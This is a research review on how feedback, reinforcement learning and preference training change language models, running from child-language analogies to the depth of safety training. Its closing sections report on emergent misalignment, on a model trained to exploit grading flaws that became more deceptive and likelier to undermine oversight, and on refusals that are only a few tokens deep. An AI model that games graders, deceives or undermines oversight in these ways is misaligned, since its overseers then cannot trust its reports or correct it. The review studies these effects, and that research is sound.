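Other researchers have rewarded models for communicating successfully, without using real parents' reactions. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) rewarded one model when another could correctly answer a question about a passage using only the first model's summary. This didn't work for a model trained from scratch. The training did change what a pretrained model wrote, and a penalty for length led to a telegraphic style. But the training, which lasted only 240 steps, didn't reduce grammatical errors or improve BLiMP scores.

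*Wanting to be Understood* (Xu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) used a setup closer to a conversation at home. A model with 2.9 million parameters (adjustable weights) was first pretrained on about 725,000 words that parents had said to babies up to a year old. Google's Gemini, a large commercial model, then played the parent in 25-turn conversations and scored each of the small model's replies for how easy it was to understand.

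The scores rose during training, and the model's replies became more like the speech of real 20-month-olds, but its grammar did not improve. In a test that required endings on invented words, such as "two wugs", it got five of 11 items right before the conversations and four afterwards. Its internal grouping of words into nouns, verbs and other classes stayed the same. This is partly because Gemini's instructions allowed ungrammatical utterances to get high scores. Real parents may be similar, since those in Brown and Hanlon's study also seemed to understand ungrammatical sentences.

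Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, pretrained a larger model, with 135 million parameters, on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They tried four rewards with RL, including similarity to a reply written by an even larger model. They also tried DPO, pairing a child's real reply to a caregiver with a random utterance by a child.

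None of these methods produced a clear gain in grammar. The BLiMP score began at 56.1% and ended between 55.1% and 56.4%, while Zorro fell from 65.5% to between 62.5% and 65.2%. DPO with real replies did make the model better at telling a real reply from a random one, raising its accuracy from 64.3% to 68.4%. These results are as expected, because a random utterance is no more likely to be ungrammatical than a real reply, so the pairs didn't train the model to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

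### Feedback combined with demonstrations

In all these experiments, the feedback came after pretraining. An earlier study, *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024), mixed the two from the start and compared feedback with and without good examples. An untrained GPT-2 model, the student, completed a sentence from its first five tokens as a trial. A fully trained GPT-2, the teacher, completed the same sentence as a demonstration. After every three ordinary steps of next-token training, the student had one step of RL on the trial and the demonstration.

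The reward depended on how advanced the text was for the student's stage of training. A third network estimated the step n̂ at which a model would normally write such text, and the reward was log(n̂/n), where n was the student's current step. A sentence typical of step 5,000 would earn a positive reward at step 500 and a negative one at step 50,000.

The researchers measured how many steps the student took to get halfway to its best performance at predicting common words. On a corpus designed to resemble what children hear and read, this took about 870 steps with exposure alone, 790 with trials added, 400 with demonstrations added, and 130 with both. On a second corpus, made up of books, adding only trials made learning slightly slower than exposure alone.

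Scoring the student's own attempts therefore helped little unless the student also saw a better example. This resembles Saxton's finding with invented verbs, where the correct form helped most when it came straight after the child's own attempt. However, the demonstrations also gave the student extra exposure to language from a teacher that had trained for 100,000 steps, ten times as long as the student. This extra exposure may explain much of the faster learning. The advantage was also temporary, as students trained only on text eventually learned about as many words.

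Ma and colleagues measured vocabulary, not grammar, so their results don't conflict with the failures on minimal pairs. But the results raise the possibility that feedback mainly affects how soon a model learns something. Experiments that test a model only at the end of training would miss this effect.

### The scale of these experiments

Ten million words is suitable for questions about children, but language models in general use have billions of parameters and learn from far more text. Liu and colleagues also tested only one model design, with two layers. Both rewards that clearly helped had smaller effects after 10 million words of pretraining than after 1 million. A model trained on more text makes fewer basic errors, so feedback has less to correct, but two amounts of pretraining are too few to establish a trend.

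The largest of these comparisons found a similar result for grammar. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on 900 million words, then trained it on stories with interactive reinforcement learning, using another million words. Its scores on formal grammar hardly changed, though it became better at keeping track of people and objects in a text. The rewards were not based on caregivers' reactions.

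None of these studies tested rewards from real caregivers on a model with billions of parameters. Such a model would rarely leave out a subject or an article, so the experiment would need to target errors it still makes. The amount of feedback also needs testing. Liu and colleagues varied the exposure a hundredfold but set the same maximum number of RL rounds for every model, so their results don't show whether a few thousand scores would have had as much effect as several million.

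## How does a corrective signal change what a model is likely to say?

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. A token v with logit z_v has probability p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where the sum runs over all tokens u. Because the probabilities add up to one, lowering one of them raises others. A low rating for an answer does not identify the right one, so what replaces the answer depends on how the update works and which alternatives were already likely.

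### Updating the scores

Raising token y's score, z_y, raises its probability, p_y, at a rate of p_y(1 − p_y), while raising the score of another token v lowers p_y at a rate of p_y·p_v. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) use these rates in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* to work out the effect of making a correct sampled token more probable or a wrong one less probable. Next-token training raises the logarithm of p_y instead of p_y, which divides both rates by p_y.

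| Training signal | Change to the score of token y | Change to the score of any other token v |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on y | +(1 − p_y) | −p_v |
| Reward for a correct sample y | +p_y(1 − p_y) | −p_y·p_v |
| Penalty for a wrong sample y | −p_y(1 − p_y) | +p_y·p_v |

Rewarding an answer therefore produces the same update as demonstrating it, multiplied by the probability the model already gave that answer. A penalty produces the same update as a reward, but in the opposite direction.

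A penalty alone shifts probability toward answers that exposure to data has already made likely. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It samples the first, which is wrong, and the training program applies one penalty step of size 1. The scores change by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, making the new probabilities about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. An alternative that started at 0.0001 would gain only 0.00006 on its score and end at about 0.000107. After five such penalties, the probabilities of the three answers are 0.19, 0.69 and 0.12. If the third answer is right, the model has mostly swapped one wrong answer for another.

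A demonstration specifies the answer, so it can raise the probability of one that the model would almost never produce. One next-token training step of size 1 on the third answer raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.31. The same step on an answer with probability 0.0001 would make it about four times as likely.

Real training differs from this example in two ways. First, the objective Zhu and colleagues used in their experiments divides by the probability an answer had when the model sampled it. This removes the factor p_y, so the first penalty would change the probabilities to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The alternatives still gain in proportion to their own probabilities. Second, the training program can't set scores one by one, because it changes weights that many tokens and questions share.

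### How far a reward can move a model

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual objective for tasks with checkable answers. It is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's own answers. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for the probability gives

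π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a complete answer to a given question, and π*(y) is its probability at the optimum. π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly moving away from the reference model is penalised. ∝ means "proportional to", because the values still have to be scaled to add up to one.

Suppose a model behaves in some unwanted way in 90% of its answers, and the developer wants to cut this to 1%. The odds of the behaviour must fall from 9:1 to 1:99, a factor of 891. Since ln 891 is about 6.8, answers with the behaviour must score about 6.8β lower than answers without it. Each further tenfold cut requires roughly another 2.3β.

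Zhu and colleagues compared their methods with PPO and GRPO, two common RL algorithms, and set β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to 0.001 for both. A right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1, a gap of 2,000β, so the optimal model would almost never give a wrong answer. With β this small, the penalty barely limits how far the model moves, which depends mainly on how long training lasts and which answers the model samples.

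If π_ref(y) is zero, no reward can make the model produce y. Rare answers can also be hard to promote, because RL scores only the answers that the model produces. The formula assumes instead that every answer receives its reward, in which case a reward gap of 13.7β would make a one-in-a-million answer as likely as one that started at 90%.

### Errors that never come up

Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 questions, or 60,000 answers in one pass through the data. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear about six times in that sample, but one that occurs once in a million would probably not appear at all. Training can't penalise a fault that doesn't appear in the sample, just as an adult can't recast a plural that a cautious child avoids saying. A chatbot that gives a billion answers would still produce the rarer fault about a thousand times.

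Endless repetition rarely appears in training samples, so RL has little opportunity to penalise it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) addresses this by using the internal features of three Qwen models to steer one extra answer per question towards repetition. This provided an effective signal against repetition while largely preserving the models' other abilities.

A penalty for one fault may also reduce similar faults, because they depend on some of the same weights. But if a fault never appears in the samples, developers can't tell from those samples whether the penalty has made it less likely.

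GRPO can miss common errors too. It compares each answer with the others the model gave to the same question, so if all eight answers are wrong, none is worse than average and the reward produces no update.

### Training with penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on competition problems from the MATH dataset. To separate the effects of reward and penalty, they trained one version of each model only by rewarding its right answers and another only by penalising its wrong ones. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

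| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Penalties, plus rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

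Training with penalties alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO or GRPO did. Training with rewards alone did almost as well on a single attempt but reduced the variety of the model's solutions. Given four or more attempts, the model did worse on MATH than it had before this training. Each reward makes the sampled solution more likely and all the others less likely, including other correct ones. The model then samples the same solution more often and is rewarded for it again.

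The AIME differences are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems. The gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

Qwen3-4B's results are good evidence that penalties can bring out an existing ability. The model has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length, and the researchers trained it with that mode off. After training with penalties alone, it scored 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it scored in thinking mode. Training with rewards alone brought no improvement.

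Zhu and colleagues studied only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics. Performance declined noticeably when they continued penalty-only training for hundreds of steps, but not when they added the small reward.

Averaged over everything the model might say, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones produce the same update, so penalties are not a better kind of signal. Suppose the third answer in the earlier example is right and the other two are wrong. Rewarding the third changes the scores by −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09. Penalising the first changes them by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, and penalising the second by +0.18, −0.21 and +0.03. The two penalties add up to −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09, the same as the reward. The totals match because making right answers more probable is the same as making wrong ones less probable.

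The difference must therefore come from training on a limited number of samples. With eight answers per question, rewards favour whichever right answers happened to come up, while penalties spread probability from the sampled wrong answers over all other answers. A model that is usually right also gets more rewards than penalties, with most of the rewards coming from easy problems and most of the penalties from hard ones.

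Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of problem difficulty in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each only on problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes, where every update is a penalty, raised Pass@256 above the untrained model's on two hard tests. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. The effect of training therefore seems to depend on both which problems the model trains on and whether it gets rewards or penalties.

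Penalties can also reduce variety. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this happens because the most likely alternative gains the most probability. Whether variety falls depends on which answer the training program penalises. Penalising an answer with probability 0.6 evens out the probabilities. But penalising an answer with probability 0.0001, with a step of size 1 and without the factor p_y, raises the most likely answer from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowers the answers at 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.25 and 0.07. Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

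RL mostly penalises things the model is fairly likely to say, which may be why variety survived in Zhu's experiments. In preference training, by contrast, the rejected answer may be one the model would hardly ever write. However, a long answer in RL can still contain unlikely tokens, and *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in RL too.

### Learning from wrong answers and near misses

Hamdan and Yuret trained two add-ons for Mistral-7B, one on correct answers and one on incorrect answers, and found a larger benefit from the incorrect ones. Without an add-on, the model scored 60% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The first add-on, trained on correct answers to 6,615 questions, raised this to 66%. Subtracting the second add-on's log-probabilities from the first's raised it to 81%. Replacing the first add-on with the original model made little difference, so the correct answers contributed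 little to this result.

The wrong answers were a form of exposure during training, unlike the penalties in RL, and became negative evidence only through the subtraction at test time. The researchers tested the method only on multiple-choice questions because two add-ons combined this way can't easily generate text.

The kind of wrong answer also mattered, and the most plausible ones helped most. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the correct answer is "table salt", and examples of wrong answers are "salt water" (a near miss from the same question), "reduce the energy requirements" (from a different science question) and "is playing the piano" (from an unrelated test). Training on correct answers had hardly reduced the probability of near misses, but the second add-on learned to tell them from correct answers.

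But even the unrelated answers, which can't have taught the model anything about compounds, raised accuracy to 70%, more than correct answers achieved alone. Subtracting the second set of log-probabilities may cancel out whatever makes an answer likely regardless of the question, such as common words. In that case, part of the improvement comes from the scoring method rather than from information about errors.

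Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a text, rose similarly, from 85% with correct examples alone to 96% with both correct and wrong ones. A language model wrote the wrong endings, so the add-on may have learned partly to recognise machine-written text.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, used near misses in preference training. They trained a model to write convincing mathematical solutions that end in a wrong answer. These served as the rejected answers in DPO for three models that had already been through RL. The average over seven tests rose from 39.4% to 39.9%, from 32.1% to 32.7% and from 24.5% to 24.8%. (The abstract reports an improvement of 2.03% over RL-trained models, but this matches the gap to a model that was fine-tuned on wrong solutions after RL.)

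Wrong answers collected by ordinary sampling lowered the average for all three models. Near misses worked better, but they added very little to the gains RL had already produced. The near misses also came from another model, so training on them didn't correct the learner's own mistakes.

### How DPO can lower the preferred answer

DPO follows from the formula for π*, which one can rearrange to give the reward as r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) explains the usual assumption about people's choices. The probability that someone prefers answer w to answer l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). DPO puts the model being trained in place of π* and minimises

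−log σ(β·[log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

The constant cancels, so developers don't need to train a separate reward model. But the loss depends only on how the two answers compare. If both start at a probability of 0.3, and the preferred one falls to 0.2 while the rejected one falls to 0.02, the loss improves. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that both probabilities can fall this way during training of Pythia-410M, a small open model.

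If training could change each score separately, DPO would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's. DPO doesn't always do this, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) attributes to the way a model computes scores. Each token has a list of numbers, and the model computes the token's score by multiplying these by the numbers in its internal state and adding up the results. DPO moves the internal state along the difference between the preferred token's list and the rejected one's.

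In a made-up example, "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2). Moving the state by that amount raises the score of "No" by 2 and lowers that of "Never" by 2, but it raises that of "Yes" by 4. This happens because "No" and "Never" have the same first number, so subtracting one from the other removes the part of their meaning that distinguishes them from "Yes".

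Training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single question, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely. They also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred answers.

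Comparing a near miss with the right answer therefore shows exactly what was wrong, but the small difference between them also makes side effects more likely. Hamdan and Yuret avoided this problem by training separate add-ons for right and wrong answers. In DPO, it helps to check how similarly the model represents the two answers internally, since Razin and colleagues found that similar wording poorly predicted which pairs caused side effects.

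### Are negative constraints better than positive preferences?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from results such as Zhu's, arguing that negative constraints are structurally superior to positive preferences. Cheng reasons that whether one answer is better than another depends on the context and on many qualities that affect each other, while an error is either present or absent and people can check for it independently. Each prohibition rules out some answers, so with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

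This is a position paper without new experiments, and the mathematics doesn't support such a general claim. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the optimal policy π* unchanged, so scoring wrong answers −1 and right ones 0 has the same optimum as scoring them 0 and +1. Any advantage of penalties must come from how training reaches that optimum with limited samples. In Zhu's experiments, combining penalties with some reward did at least as well as penalties alone on nearly every measure and was more stable.

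How well correction works also depends on the number of possible errors. There are 365 wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Each can be checked and ruled out separately, but telling the model the right date once is far more efficient. Cheng's argument works better when there are few ways to go wrong and most other answers are fine, as with a rule against revealing a password.

Cheng also blames positive preferences for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, because annotators often prefer answers that agree with them. But annotators with this bias could just as easily mark disagreement as an error, in which case the fault would be in their judgement rather than the kind of signal.

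Cheng concedes that prohibitions may not be enough for helpfulness, creativity or tone, and proposes them mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This position is more reasonable, but the birthday example shows that even factual accuracy sometimes requires positive evidence.

### Can RL teach what the base model could not do?

If a correction mainly shifts probability between answers the model could already give, RL might never add a new ability. Yue and colleagues argued for something close to this in 2025. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarises their results: models trained with RL did better on a single attempt, but their base models often caught up when both had many attempts.

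Chen and colleagues question this use of Pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 256 attempts, this chance is almost 1 at p = 1/8, so raising p further makes no visible difference. But if p falls from 0.01 to 0.001 on a harder problem, the chance drops from 92% to 23%. Pass@256 can therefore fall overall even though the model has learned to solve some new problems.

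Some problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before training became solvable early in reinforcement learning, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, accuracy on one attempt, averaged over two hard tests, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

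This is decent evidence that RL can extend what a model solves in practice, but not that it creates abilities the model entirely lacked. Some of the "new" solutions were probably very rare before, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

Other results suggest that the effect of a corrective signal changes during training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL to a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose early and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving.

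The effect of RL also depends on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both Pass@1 and Pass@32. When SFT on the same questions came first, RL mostly made the model more consistent. The paper's proposed explanation is that SFT had already shown the model the solutions, leaving less for it to discover during RL.

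*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) points out that almost all the evidence on both sides comes from mathematics and coding, and that lucky final answers can inflate Pass@k. Qu's experiment reduces this inflation by checking every step, and controls what each model has been trained on. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

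Qu trained three small models on the separate operations until they performed each one almost perfectly. None solved a single mixed problem on the test, even with 64 attempts per problem. RL made no difference to two of the models, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward.

A few demonstrations changed this. After 100 examples of mixed problems, one of these two models, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 6% on a single attempt, and RL then raised this to 45%. With 300 examples, RL raised it from 75% to 99%. These results show that RL can greatly improve a skill once examples have taught the model to succeed some of the time. Qu didn't test whether more demonstrations would have worked as well, so we can't conclude that RL was the better way to continue.

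The third model, Gemma-3-1B, improved from 0% to 48% on average without any mixed examples. Qu found from its training records that, before RL began, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to improve the model.

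## How deep and how wide do post-training changes go?

RL took Gemma-3-1B from solving none of Qu's mixed problems to solving about half of them. This score doesn't show how much of the model changed, or whether it behaves differently on other tasks. Depth is how much of a model's output and internal computation a stage of training changes. Width is how far the change extends beyond the situations in the training data. If training only makes a model more likely to open a reply with "I cannot", the change is shallow, but it is also wide if the model then refuses kinds of harmful request that never appeared in training.

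### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues found that 1,000 examples were enough to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions well. They proposed what is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, demonstrations and corrections mostly select among behaviours the model has already learned from exposure to data.

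*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. Developers can adapt a model by training it on few examples, by changing few of its weights, or by writing a good prompt without changing any weights. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning, and that retraining only a model's output layer doesn't make it good at mathematical reasoning. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial".

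Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore measure how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A 4,358-bit program, about the size of 90 words of plain text, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better.

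This is good evidence that adapting a model can take very little information. But a little information can change a lot. "Answer in French" is only 16 characters long and changes nearly every word of the reply. The measure also leaves out the work of finding the short program, and that work may require a full training dataset.

The same study compared models before and after post-training. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, while programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly helped the post-trained version. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But for SmolLM3, a smaller model, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Either post-training added some ability, or the researchers missed a better program for the pretrained model. Their method can't rule out the second possibility. Both models had seen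 training examples for GSM8K during post-training.

### Changes to the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into a reply post-training changes a model's predictions. They gave pretrained and post-trained versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the same harmful answers to 330 requests. At each token, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

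The post-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Supplying a refusal as the opening words reduced that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The pretrained model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so post-training only needed to make the model likely to begin with one.

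A shallow change is enough to make a harmful answer much less likely because the probability of a whole answer equals the probability of its first token times the probability of everything after it, given that token. If training cuts the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0005, the harmful answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the probability of the rest stays the same.

Qi and colleagues blame the training data, which lacks replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. People don't write such replies as demonstrations, and RL doesn't supply them either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

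They supplied the missing examples by fine-tuning the Llama model on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse from the start, and half the time after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour. Afterwards, the difference from the pretrained model extended much further into the reply, and the model was far better at recovering from a bad start. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

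These were demonstrations, so positive evidence can deepen a change if it covers the right situations. Preference training can also deepen a change. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

A model's output can also give an incomplete picture of its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful reply gets longer, it becomes easier to distinguish from a harmless one using the model's internal states, even when the model keeps writing it. This difference is clearest when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. It doesn't necessarily come from safety training, since a pretrained model may also represent harmful and harmless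 text differently.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal state. This state is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of change to that list. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites this among several findings that a few dimensions can account for broad changes in behaviour. Such results identify what refusal depends on, but don't measure how much else post-training changed.

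### Changes to weights and to the choice of words

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after each stage of post-training.

| Stage | Share of weights left unchanged |
|---|---|
| SFT | 6–15% |
| DPO | 81–95% |
| RL | 69–86% |

Correction doesn't necessarily change a model less than exposure does, since SFT also left most weights unchanged when developers trained the model on its own successful answers. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main factor is how close the training text is to what the model would have written. Their explanation fits next-token training, where the update is small if the demonstrated token was already likely.

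"Unchanged" may also include weights that changed very little, because these models store weights at low precision and rounding can erase tiny changes. The changes that remained were spread across nearly all layers. Within each weight matrix, they had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they didn't reduce to a few simple patterns.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, makes a similar comparison of model outputs. The team took mathematical solutions written by RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared each version's next-token probabilities with the original model's. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions with one RL method and at more than 98% with a more constrained one. The largest differences tended to come at the start of a solution. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions than RL did.

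Replacing a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the RL model's choices as it generated text progressively recovered the gains from RL. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the RL model's solutions erased those gains.

RL mostly changed choices the original model was uncertain about. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that 5% of tokens in mathematical text accounted for about half of the total change, and that the model's uncertainty about a token before RL almost perfectly predicted the token's rank by amount of change. This is expected because a reward hardly changes the score of a token that the model was already nearly sure to choose.

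However, this pattern depends on the method. The less constrained method in the Qwen team's study also overrode some confident predictions. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes an RL method that often made a token the most likely choice even though the original model had given it a probability below 0.001. It did so more than ten times as often as the comparison methods.

### A poorer fit to human behaviour

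Many tokens in mathematical solutions, such as the digits of a sum, leave little choice, so testing models on mathematics may make post-training look shallower than it is. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on a much wider range of tasks. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word, such as "seaplane", and another if it was not, such as "bunkpunk". The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the key the person had pressed.

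In almost every comparison, the pretrained model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version did. The average difference (d) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These differences are small, but they appeared in three model families and in every area of psychology tested. In the Qwen family, the difference for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the newer pretrained models predicted people better than the older ones.

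After post-training, the models' most probable answer matched people's choices less often than before. Their failure to capture the variety in people's choices therefore isn't just a result of putting too much probability on that answer. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models pick up human habits and biases from text, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

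This is strong evidence that post-training affects far more than the opening of a refusal, since developers are unlikely to have aimed it at word-recognition experiments. It is compatible with the Qwen team's results because the psychology tests score only the points where a person made a choice, and models are often uncertain there too. A change to a small share of tokens could therefore affect hundreds of experiments. The post-trained models had usually been through SFT as well, which changes more of the output than RL does.

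Training after pretraining does not always cause this loss. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in some of the experiments, predicted people's responses on new tasks better than it had before fine-tuning (d = 0.28). The content of the training data seems to matter more here than its timing.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The clearest examples of wide changes come from training that made models worse. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about unrelated subjects. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate depends heavily on the questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of answers were misaligned,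 compared with 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching. The same insecure code therefore had different effects depending on what it suggested about the assistant that wrote it.

Betley's training consisted entirely of demonstrations, so a wide change doesn't require correction. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that it doesn't require demonstrations either. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and the advice in every field produced broad misalignment. They also used RL to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and got similar results in many fields. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so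 the researchers suspect that training activated something already present in the model.

The effects of narrow training don't always spread so far. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that exploited flaws in the grading of real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly malicious.

### Why a small change can spread

To find out what the bad advice had changed, Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal states into about 2.1 million features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models. Features for sarcasm, manipulation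 and role-play became stronger, while those for refusal and empathetic language became weaker. Most of the changed features had no obvious connection to alignment.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before a model is fine-tuned on bad advice. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical replies after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. For each of four unrelated subjects, the differences between the model's internal states formed a small set of directions, and these sets overlapped far more than chance would predict. When he removed these directions throughout the fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference.

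This is fairly strong evidence that the bad advice worked through a general representation of what kind of speaker the model was imitating. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't separate the broad effect from the narrow one. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the difference in the model's own answers between training on insecure code and training on code for teaching. Models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers at least as often, though both rates were low. All his results come from one model.

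A change like this can be shallow by one measure and wide by another. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer in each of ten unrelated situations, and the score of that answer depends partly on the same internal quantity in all ten, such as how reckless the speaker is. Training in one situation raises this quantity enough to add 3.2 to the score. The chance of a harmful answer then rises to about 20% in all ten situations, although only one internal quantity has changed.

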